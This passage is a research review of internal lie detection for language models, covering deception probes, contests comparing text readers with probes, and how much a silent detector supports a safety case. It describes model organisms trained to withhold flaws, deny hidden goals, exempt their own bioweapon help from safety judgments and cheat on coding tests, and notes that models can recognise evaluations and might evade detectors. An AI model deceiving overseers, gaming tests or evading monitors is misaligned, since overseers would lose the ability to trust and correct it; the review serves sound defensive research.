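The final model organism reported 92.5% of the easy flaws and none of the hard ones, although the original model had found 71% of the hard ones. It still reported none of the hard flaws after ten rounds of questioning by another model, while six comparison organisms reported between 31% and 57%. Limited further training barely weakened the behaviour, but longer training on unrelated conversations brought back many of the hidden answers.

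This is a much harder test for methods of extracting hidden knowledge, but it is not clearly a test of strategic deception. In its reasoning, the organism treats withholding as a policy to follow and doesn't describe a larger aim. "Hard" flaws were also defined by type, so the organism may have learned which types to withhold without considering what the overseer could find. Finke and colleagues measured retention by checking whether the flaw was named in the chain of thought, so the circularity remains, because a monitor that could read the reasoning would find the answer there.

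### Could a detector work even if nobody can show it?

A detector trained on simple lies might still work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept this but object that nobody can yet test whether it does. The results from the two organisms with the same denial make it more plausible that such a detector could work, because Hollinsworth and colleagues had trained their probe mainly on lies that contradicted the conversation.

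That possibility is a good reason to continue the research. A detector with an unknown error rate can still help researchers choose which conversations to investigate, since an investigation may turn up evidence that doesn't depend on the detector. Better detectors could also help them find the examples they lack.

An assurance claim is different because it relies on the detector *not* raising a flag. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceiving its overseers, and the detector has a 1% chance of flagging an honest model. If the detector would catch a deceptive model 95% of the time, a clean result lowers that estimate to about 0.6%. If it would catch one only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the estimate to only about 9%. A developer who has tested the detector only on prompted lies and model organisms doesn't know which of these figures is closer to the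 truth.

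## Do probes add anything to reading what the model writes?

A developer can look for lies by having a person or another language model read what the model writes, without using the model's activations. Adding a probe is worthwhile only if it catches lies that a careful reader would miss, or does the same job with much less labor or compute.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies. A reader catches 80 of them and a probe catches 60. If all 60 are among the reader's 80, the probe adds nothing. If the 60 include 15 of the 20 that the reader missed, the two together catch 95. The separate scores are the same in both cases, so a better test compares how many lies the reader catches with and without the probe, at the same rate of false alarms.

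*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack et al., 2025) measures how much probes add to reading a model's text. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite it among the papers in which probes did at least as well as text-only monitors, but describe the overall record as mixed. In a 2026 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, white-box methods did not improve the performance of an AI agent that audited other models.

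The comparison also depends on how much of the model's text the judge sees. A judge that could read the chain of thought reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained-in lies that Cooney and colleagues tested, beating both probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues hid the reasoning from their text-only monitors because they expect that future models' reasoning may reveal less.

### Asking the model

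One of the simplest alternatives to a probe is to ask the model whether its statement was true. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on 32 dishonest model organisms in *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection Techniques on a Diverse Suite of Dishonest Models* (2025). According to the November 2025 edition of the research review *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the models' classifications of their own statements had an AUROC of 0.82. The best method reached 0.88 by using a version of the model fine-tuned for honesty as the classifier. Truth probes and several other more elaborate techniques did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning.

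Even an AUROC of 0.88 is not very high. If scores for lies and for honest answers formed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about a quarter of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Larger models may do better, since Hopkins and colleagues got 0.98 to 0.99 from a 235-billion-parameter model with prompting alone.

Asking a model whether it lied can be useful even if it always denies it. Suppose the model gives an admission a probability of 5% after a lie and 0.1% after an honest answer. It will nearly always write a denial in both cases, but anyone who can see the probabilities can tell the two cases apart.

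Hollinsworth and colleagues used this measure as a baseline for their probes. On eight model organisms trained to deny a hidden goal, its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their largest probe, so the probe had no overall advantage over asking a question and comparing the probabilities of two replies. But on AI agents carrying out hidden tasks, the best probe for each of the three largest models flagged more of the harmful steps than the model's own replies did, at a 1% false positive rate.

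### A contest between readers and probes

Aletheia's Quest, the July 2026 contest in which the did-you-lie baseline did poorly, allowed a more direct comparison. Under the plan in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams would create the datasets, and the final ranking would use each detector's average AUROC on test sets the entrants had not seen. The labels came from comparing each statement with what the model said when it was under no pressure to lie, much as in the MASK benchmark.

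The contest had two tracks. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, ask the suspect model more questions and consult a trusted judge, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. The white-box track also gave the detector the suspect model's activations and output probabilities. Detectors had no internet access and had to process 400 conversations within 30 minutes.

EleutherAI published results for the organisers' baselines and its own final entries on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three model families:

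| Detector | Track | Iris | Notus | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge baseline | Black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Mean probe baseline | White-box | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| Follow-up probe baseline | White-box | 0.740 | 0.523 | 0.632 |
| Did-you-lie probe baseline | White-box | 0.561 | 0.569 | 0.565 |
| EleutherAI's final entry | Black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI's final entry | White-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

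The baseline judge's overall lead over the probes comes almost entirely from Iris, which it had nearly solved before the contest began. All four baselines were close to chance on Notus.

EleutherAI improved on the baseline judge by splitting its task into steps. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims, leaving out any persona, hedging or filler. Finally, it judged twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with the two options in opposite orders to cancel any preference based on their order.

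The white-box entry used the same method and added two signals from the suspect. For the first, the team showed the suspect its own conversation as if for an outside audit and asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest. The second was a linear probe, which the team used only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no claims it could check. The 0.019 gain in AUROC therefore probably came more from asking the suspect than from probing it, although EleutherAI does not report the two contributions separately. Balanced accuracy rose more, from 0.832 to 0.890, so the extra signals may have helped more with setting the threshold than with ranking.

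A team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI on the last day, scoring about 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track, again a gap of about 0.02. These validation scores are probably optimistic, because teams could submit a new version every half hour and use the scores to adjust the next one. The organisers had not announced the final test results when EleutherAI wrote its account, and don't appear to have published them since.

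A high score in the white-box track does not necessarily show that the suspect's activations were useful. For example, Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* uses the trusted judge's activations instead of the suspect's. EleutherAI suspects most strong white-box entries were mainly black-box methods with a little internal information added.

EleutherAI had tried to make more use of probes, training more than ten linear ones. Often a probe did well on the development data but dropped to chance or below on the leaderboard. After the contest, the team ran five of them on a broader collection of 28 datasets, covering factual lies, denials of knowledge, sandbagging and concealment by agents. Each probe did very well on some datasets but had a statistically significant reversal on at least one, giving honest answers higher scores than lies.

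With so many datasets, one reversal per probe could be partly luck, but Moustafa and colleagues found AUROCs as low as 0.13, so such reversals do happen. A reversal is worse than an ordinary failure if a developer combines the probe with a reader, because the probe would then lower the combined score of the lies it was supposed to catch. EleutherAI's explanation is that the probes find real signals whose relationship to lying changes with the context. It suggests running many narrow probes, for features such as whether a reply is factually inaccurate, and having a judge decide when each one is relevant.

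### The same reply 120 times

The strong black-box results also have a problem. EleutherAI tested Gemma 3 27B on several hundred trivia questions, asking each one five times. It kept 60 questions that Gemma always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired all 120 with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply is a false denial for the questions Gemma always answered correctly and honest for the rest.

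The replies are identical, so their wording can't show which ones are lies. Three judge models from different families still separated the lies from the honest replies, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have used their own ability to answer each question as a proxy for Gemma's. If a judge can answer a question easily, Gemma probably can too, which makes its claim of ignorance suspicious.

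Several checks support this explanation. EleutherAI removed the reply and asked Qwen 3.5 9B only whether it knew the answer to the question. This predicted the labels about as well as judging the reply had. Whether Qwen could answer the question correctly was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Both among questions the judge knew and among those it didn't, its ability to separate lies from honest replies was indistinguishable from chance. The judges were also at chance when the suspect denied something about itself, where there was no external fact to check.

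The shortcut works because language models learn from much of the same text. In this experiment, when one of the two models did not know an answer, the other also did not know it about 96% of the time, compared with an overall rate of about 23%.

A simple calculation shows how the shortcut would fail as the suspect's knowledge grew. Imagine a judge that flags "I don't know" whenever it knows the answer itself. Let t be the share of the suspect's false denials for which the judge knows the answer, and f the share of its honest denials for which the judge does. Counting ties as half, the judge's AUROC is:

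AUROC = (1 + t − f) / 2

If t is 68% and f is 4%, the AUROC is 0.82. Suppose instead that the suspect's knowledge is much more specialised, and the judge can answer only 10% of the questions the suspect lies about. With f unchanged, the AUROC falls to 0.53. The errors would also be dangerous, because the judge would treat the question as too hard for anyone and accept the denial as honest.

The difficulty of the question is a spurious feature for this judge, as "Banana" was for unsupervised probes. A developer who tested the judge on trivia would see a respectable score and might conclude that it recognises dishonesty, and testing it on more trivia would not reveal the problem. In most of the contest's data, the lies were also about facts about the world. One suspect claimed that Fiji was a brand of bottled water and not a country. A judge can reject that claim by checking the fact, without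 any evidence about what the suspect believes, but it can't check a lie about the suspect's own aims this way.

The judges in this experiment were estimating whether Gemma knew the answer. Gemma's activations may contain that information directly, and a probe that detected it reliably would not depend on how much the judge knew.

### The case for looking inside

FAR.AI's Deception Team argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that text-only monitoring may force developers to choose between a monitor they can trust and one strong enough to supervise an advanced model.

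The team trained two model organisms to illustrate the risks. The first judges the safety of conversations accurately, except that it always declares a conversation safe if it helped with biological weapons in that conversation. Nothing in the conversation states which model wrote it, so the organism has to recognise its own writing. The second organism cheats on programming problems by writing code that works only for the given test case, then argues that this is acceptable. A small Llama model accepted the solution even after being explicitly warned to look for this kind of cheating.

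A linear probe avoids the dilemma because it has no aims and doesn't need a stronger model to run it. FAR.AI's team expects that a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning would hide deception less easily from a probe than from a text-only monitor. The team reasons that models depend on their existing representations to do their work, and that training puts less direct pressure on those representations than on the output.

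The researchers trained the two organisms to fail in this way, so they show that such failures are possible, not that they are common. The contest results also support what FAR.AI's team acknowledged in advance, that probes may generalise less well than a judge built on a language model. This is because the judge starts with broad knowledge of the world, whereas a probe starts with random weights and has to learn everything from its training data.

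Hollinsworth and colleagues, who also work at FAR.AI, tested this with much more data, and their results are the best evidence so far that probes can beat monitors that read only the text. In the simulated workplaces of SHADE-Arena, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text-only monitor. In BashArena, the probe had 0.980 and the monitor 0.976. The gap was larger at a 1% false positive rate. On the largest Qwen model, one of their probes had a detection rate 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a strong open model, for steps taken after the hidden task began.

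The comparison gives the probes an advantage because the agent had been told to carry out the hidden task and its activations could reflect that instruction, whereas the monitors saw neither its reasoning nor its system prompt. Some commercial monitors also did badly because their providers blocked many requests, so these results may understate what a reader could achieve.

Probes have a clearer advantage in efficiency, since they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. They could screen every answer and send only the suspicious ones to a reader that uses more resources. Hollinsworth and colleagues' scaling study used a lie detector this way to choose which training answers trusted reviewers should check. Undetected deception fell from 34% with a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% with a 405-billion-parameter one. But when the detector's training data differed from the answers it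 screened, it could flag so many honest answers that reviewing them all would be impractical.

A more natural test of lies that readers might miss uses models developed in China, which often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects without having been trained to lie for an experiment. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked several of these models 90 questions about such subjects. They considered a developer whose only available monitors were similar models, which would not object to the falsehoods. On all but the smallest model, every kind of probe they tried separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, the labels came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which identified the falsehoods from the text, so a reader with different training could catch them. The researchers also kept only the answers that Claude rated as clearly deceptive or fully truthful,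 which made the task easier.

The selection problem with model organisms also favours the reader in most comparisons, because test sets that rely on written evidence of lying contain few lies that a reader couldn't detect from the text. EleutherAI suspects that this partly explains its own black-box results. The two organisms that gave the same denial avoid the problem. A reader who sees only the denial can do no better than chance at telling the two apart, but the largest probe separated them almost perfectly.

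Even there, what the probe detects may depend on the role the model is playing. One of the organisms steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so, but behaves normally with users of the free service. The probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate when a business customer asked about the goal, but only 2% when a free user asked. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when serving free users. An auditor who questioned it only as a free user would get a clean result from both the text and the probe.

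## What happens to a safety argument that relies on internal lie detection?

An auditor who gets a clean result from a probe would like to conclude that the model is not hiding anything. Researchers proposed using internal evidence this way in 2024, before most of the test results on deception probes were available, and none of them thought the methods were ready.

### Three proposals from 2024

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for the safety of an AI system into four groups. A developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, that it is trustworthy, or that a credible AI adviser vouches for it. Lie detection would support the trustworthiness argument.

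That argument is hard to make from behaviour alone. A system that behaved well in every test may still encounter rare inputs or conditions that the tests didn't cover. Clymer and colleagues suggest an "eliciting latent knowledge" argument for such cases. The developer argues first that the system would internally represent whether its actions are safe, and second that it does represent them as harmless. If both are true, the developer doesn't have to anticipate every dangerous situation. Clymer and colleagues expected this to "require fundamental research advances". The detector also raises the same difficulty as the system, because researchers have to test it under one set of conditions and trust it under another.

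Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, considered models that covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. They split the risk into three factors:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

Internal evidence bears mainly on the middle factor. For example, researchers might find a way to tell from a model's internals whether it is trying to distinguish real chances to misbehave from fake ones, called "honeypots". Good behaviour in a honeypot is stronger evidence if the model wasn't checking for one. But Balesni and colleagues gave internal evidence only a supporting role, because the science was "too nascent to make alignment a core safety argument". They put their own ideas for probes that detect scheming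 in an appendix and called them speculative.

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024) outlines possible safety arguments for Anthropic's future models. ASL-4 is one of the levels in the company's safety policy, which sets stricter requirements for more dangerous capabilities. One sketch relies on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, and describes hypothetical work as if the developer had already done it. As a demanding check, a red team tries to build a misaligned model that can "successfully defect in a specific context while avoiding detection" by the developer's tests. Grosse warned that none of the sketches "fully succeeds" in addressing the risk of sabotage.

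### From a miss rate to a claim about belief

Cooney and colleagues worked out what such an argument would need. Their example is the claim that a model has less than a 5% probability of believing that it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. Nobody can check this claim directly, so the argument substitutes the detector's miss rate, which can be measured.

To measure the miss rate, a red team builds a set of test conversations in which a model sometimes lies about what it believes. A blue team uses the detector to try to catch the lies without flagging too many honest answers. The writer of the safety case then argues that the miss rate would be no higher on the real model, runs the detector on that model, and, if it flags nothing, counts that as evidence that the model is not lying.

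Researchers lack confirmed examples of strategic deception, so they can't test a lie detector on a fair sample of the lies that developers worry about. If the red team's lies were such a sample, it wouldn't matter what the detector measured. Even a probe that tracked sentence length would be fine as long as it kept catching 95% of them. Without that sample, the writer of a safety case needs a reason to expect the miss rate on the red team's lies to carry over to the lies that developers worry about. The obvious reason is that the detector responds to lying itself, which is why the evidence on spurious features matters so much to a safety case.

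Most of the findings on probes are *undercutting* findings, which remove the support that a piece of evidence gave to a claim without showing that the claim is false. If a smoke alarm has been silent all night and its owner finds that the battery is dead, the silence no longer means anything, but there may still be no fire. These are the steps of the argument that the findings undercut:

| What the argument needs | What undercuts it |
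|---|---|
| The detector responds to lying itself | Probes can pass ordinary tests while tracking obedience, common belief or misbehaviour in general |
| The models in the test are really lying | Most existing model organisms come with weak evidence that they hold the belief they deny |
| The miss rate carries over to the real model | The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained-in ones |
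| The model's lies are as easy to detect in use as they are under test | Models can recognise a test, sometimes without saying so |
| The tests were at least as hard as the real case | Nobody trained the models behind that 0.52 to evade a detector |

Cooney and colleagues concentrate on three gaps. One is circularity, because a lie has to be detected before it can be used to test a lie detector. The rules of the game should favour the red team, so that the measured miss rate is, if anything, too high, but keeping only provable lies may lower it.

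Another gap is that a capable model might notice that someone is evaluating a lie detector, lie obviously during the evaluation, and save its subtler lies for deployment. Cooney and colleagues knew of no study of this for lie detectors, though models do recognise tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Tools that translate activations into text turned up cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. This shows only that the model could recognise a test, and deliberately making its lies easier to detect would be a much more elaborate strategy.

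Cooney and colleagues think this gap may be easier to close than it looks. A red team can easily score whether a model evaded a detector, so it could train its models to evade as well as they can, which would make it harder for them to hold back. But this extra training might also change the beliefs that made the models' statements lies.

The remaining gap is that a red team has far less computing power and data than a company training a frontier model, and less freedom in how it trains. If the company's training happens to favour lies that are hard to detect, the red team's models may be too easy to catch to stand in for the company's model. More generally, training a model against a detector can teach it to lie without setting the detector off, which makes the readings uninformative. Cooney and colleagues don't expect anyone to make the full argument with high confidence at present, and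 they are unsure whether a fully satisfactory version will ever be possible.

### What a silent detector is worth

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is deceiving its overseers about its goals. The developer asks the model about those goals once, and an internal lie detector does not flag the answer. The detector flags 1% of honest answers as lies.

Picture 1,000 such models, 200 of them deceptive. Of the 800 honest ones, 792 stay below the threshold. If the detector catches 31% of the deceptive ones, the other 138 also stay below it. So 138 of the 930 silent models are deceptive, or about 15%. In general, with a starting probability p, a share of lies caught c and a false alarm rate f:

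P(deceptive, given silence) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

These are the results for four illustrative detection rates:

| Lies caught | Deceptive models still silent, out of 200 | Probability of deception after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | about 1% |
| 71% | 58 | about 7% |
| 31% | 138 | about 15% |
| 5% | 190 | about 19% |

To get below 5%, the detector has to catch about 79% of lies.

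The lower three rates are converted from results by Cooney and colleagues, assuming a false alarm rate of exactly 1%. On prompted lies, the Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy of 0.85 means it catches 71% of lies. On trained-in lies, the did-you-lie probe's median of 0.65 converts to 31%, and the Apollo probe's 0.52 to 5%. These conversions are approximate because the researchers set the 1% rate on answers to ordinary requests, and the rate on questions about hidden behaviour may be different. With the weakest of these detectors, a clean result lowers the developer's estimate only from 20% to 19%.

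The required detection rate also depends on the starting probability. A developer who starts at 10% needs a detector that catches about 53% of lies to get below 5%, while one who starts at 50% needs about 95%. Nobody has a good way to choose the starting figure. Balesni and colleagues find probabilities useful for organising an argument but think current methods of estimating them would very likely give miscalibrated results. A safety case that concludes "below 5%" should therefore show how the result changes with the starting figure, because an optimistic guess can bring the result below 5% even when the detector is weak.

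### Ten silent readings

Asking more questions could make up for a weak detector if each miss were independent of the others. Suppose the detector that catches 31% of lies flags none of ten answers in a row. A deceptive model would pass all ten with probability 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.4%, while an honest model would pass about 90% of the time. The probability of deception would then fall from 20% to about 0.7%, well below the 5% line.

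Now suppose that one spurious feature causes every miss. The detector catches every lie from 31% of deceptive models and none from the other 69%. A deceptive model then gets through ten questions exactly as often as it gets through one. After ten silent readings, the probability of deception is about 16%. (It is slightly higher than after a single reading because an honest model has had ten chances to set off a false alarm, so silence has become a little less typical of honest models.)

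The second calculation is probably closer to the truth for a probe used outside its training data. For example, a probe might actually track whether an answer disobeys the instructions in the prompt. A model that has learned in training to deny its goal isn't disobeying those instructions, however the auditor words the question. The probe would therefore fail to flag all ten denials for the same reason, and asking more questions wouldn't help.

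Testing a model in a different situation can help more than asking it more questions. At a 2% false positive rate, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught 94% of one model's false denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. If the probability of deception starts at 20%, one unflagged answer in the business setting would lower it to about 1.5%. An unflagged answer in the free setting would leave it at 20%, because the probe flags lies there no more often than honest answers.

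The same problem arises when a developer combines several detectors. If three probes were trained on similar prompted lies, they may miss the same kinds of lies, and multiplying their miss rates would again greatly underestimate how often all three miss. Claiming credit for repeated readings or several detectors therefore requires measuring how often they all miss together. This takes known lies of the right kind, which are scarce.

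### When to reopen the argument

When Cooney and colleagues corrected the Apollo probe's threshold, the share of role-play lies it detected fell from at least 96% to 73.2%, and a drop like that can invalidate a safety case that relies on the probe.

A developer who had used the original figure in a safety case would have lowered the probability of deception from 20% to 1% when the detector did not flag deception. With the corrected figure, the probability falls only to about 6.3%, which is above the 5% limit. The claim would therefore lose its support even though the model had not changed and nobody had caught it lying.

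Clymer and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem and recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case holds and "revoke certifications if evidence emerges that invalidates them". They also recommend a "risk case", in which someone argues against the safety case, as in a trial. That person would have had good reason to rerun the threshold code. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposed reusable templates, including one for updating a case as the system changes. It lists mechanistic evidence, which comes from a model's inner workings, as a separate type of evidence.

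An auditor can only do this if the safety case records what each claim depends on. For our imaginary developer, the record might look like this:

| What the claim depends on | What the developer relied on | When to reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| The share of lies caught | At least 96%, where the claim needs 79% | A correction or replication gives a figure below 79% |
| The false alarm rate | A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers | The calibration code changes, or the model's ordinary answers do |
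| The kind of lie | Lies that a prompt asked for | Someone tests the detector on trained-in lies |
| The model and the probe | One version of the model, one layer, one way of scoring | Any further training, or any change to the probe |
| The starting probability | A judgement of 20% | An incident or audit suggests that it was too low |

The second column should give both the measured value and the lowest value at which the claim still holds. A developer who had written down a minimum of 79% would have known at once that 73.2% was a problem, while a drop to 85% would have needed only a note in the file.

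The record should also include the exact wording of the question put to the model. Cooney and colleagues replaced "Did you lie in the last message?" with a question about whether the model had been honest, and trained a new probe on the replies. The median balanced accuracy across models fell from 0.82 to 0.79, but the effect varied by model. Accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.75 for one Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, while the new wording worked better for some others. An accuracy figure measured with one question therefore shouldn't be used to support a claim about an audit that used another.

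The developer also has to decide what to do with the deployed model while the safety case is under review. A finding that undercuts the detector gives no evidence that the model is dangerous, but it means that a claim the deployment relied on no longer has enough support. The cautious default would be to treat the model as if the developer had never run the detector, and check whether the rest of the safety case is strong enough.

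### The strong hope and the weak hope

The discussion so far concerns the ambitious goal of making high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Such claims require a low miss rate, measured on verified lies at a threshold fixed in advance, and good reasons to think that the rate applies to kinds of lies nobody has seen.

Current detectors fall short even on prompted lies, which are easier to detect. After a lot of work on training data and probe design, the best detector that reads a single layer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on GLM 5.1, a large open model. At a 1% false alarm rate, this would mean catching about 83% of lies. If the detector raised no alarm, a developer who had put the chance of a lie at 20% could lower that estimate to about 4%, just inside the limit. A developer who started at 50% could lower it only to about 15%.

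The weak hope, that lie detection will be one useful auditing tool among many, is much easier to fulfil. A detector only has to point investigators to some problems they would otherwise miss, without wasting too much of their time. It can still be useful if it tracks something that merely correlates with lying, such as misbehaviour in general. Testing is also simpler, because the red team only has to show that its model does something harmful and doesn't have to prove what the model believes.

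Because of this arithmetic, a detector can be useless for the strong hope and still valuable for the weak one. When the detector that catches 31% of lies raises no flag, the probability of deception barely changes, but a flag raises it from 20% to about 89%. Even a flag from the detector that catches 5% of lies would raise it to about 56%. These figures assume that false alarms are rare. If the 31% detector also flagged 10% of honest answers to the auditor's questions, a flag would raise the probability to only about 44%, which is still a good reason to investigate.

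Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone can currently validate a detector of strategic deception, but they agree that one with "any signal at all" would have several uses. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes related probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn a reward instead of doing the task properly. Researchers can often tell from an agent's actions that it cheated, so they avoid much of the difficulty of determining what it believes.

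Cooney and colleagues give arguments for working on each hope. One argument for the weak hope is that developers ultimately want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. Another is that training could probably produce a model that pursues a bad goal without being aware enough of the goal to report it. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag such a model's denial that it had the goal, because the denial would be sincere.

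One argument for the strong hope is that the most dangerous plans may require a model to know its goal in many different situations, so that it can act consistently without getting caught. Another is that behaviour is ambiguous. A single harmful action might be a mistake that will not happen again, but evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would make the action much more alarming. These seem good reasons to keep researching the strong hope, but not to rely on it before the detectors are good enough.

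A safety case can include a weak detector as long as it rests mainly on other evidence. Using Balesni and colleagues' three factors, suppose that a model is certainly capable of scheming, has a 20% chance of doing so, and would have a 10% chance of getting past the developer's safeguards if it did. The total risk is 2%. If the 31% detector flags nothing, the risk falls to about 1.5%, so the case loses little if someone later discredits the detector. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the same result would lower the risk to about 0.1%, but discrediting that detector would remove nearly all of the improvement.

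The 10% figure in this calculation has to apply to the models that the detector missed, which may be harder to stop than average. If one of the safeguards is also a probe for the same feature, a model that gets past the detector will probably get past that safeguard too, and the developer would have counted the same evidence twice.

### What developers rely on now

The leading companies now use internal evidence routinely, mostly in ways that fit the weak hope. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal systems in layers. Activation probes are "Layer 0", the first filter. Above them are a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates and a further stage of automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI tests the whole system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which gives it more information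 about the combined miss rate than testing each layer separately would.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Its approach, defence in depth, combines training for alignment with isolated test environments, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring.

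The blog post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for its Astra model, which calls the model's underlying alignment "the main lever" for avoiding harm from misalignment in a large public release. Monitoring mainly gives the company a better view of misbehaviour. That is a sensible way to treat an imperfect monitor, but it means the company needs good evidence that the model is aligned, which the strong hope was supposed to supply. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) relies instead on a combination of fixed tests, monitoring in training and deployment, and auditors who try to bring out bad behaviour.

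Anthropic practised writing a full risk assessment in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report independently. No decision depended on this conclusion, because Anthropic had found that the model, Claude Opus 4, was below the capability level at which Anthropic's policy would require such an argument.

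The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 made more use of internal evidence. It used a tool from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in which one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation, but nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions that are faithful or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used the tool to decide what to look for and confirmed their findings with independent methods, so the audit doesn't depend on knowing the tool's error rate.

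Such tools could also help with one gap in the argument about belief. If they reliably showed when a model thought it was being tested, a developer could give less weight to the results of those tests. But if they found no sign of this awareness, they might have missed it, and their miss rate would also be unknown.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic is putting more work into reading activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. As text becomes less informative, developers need white-box monitoring more. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a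 primary line of defence.

The UK government takes a similar view. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. Developers may therefore come under pressure to give internal evidence more weight in their safety cases before anyone has measured how often it misses the lies that matter.
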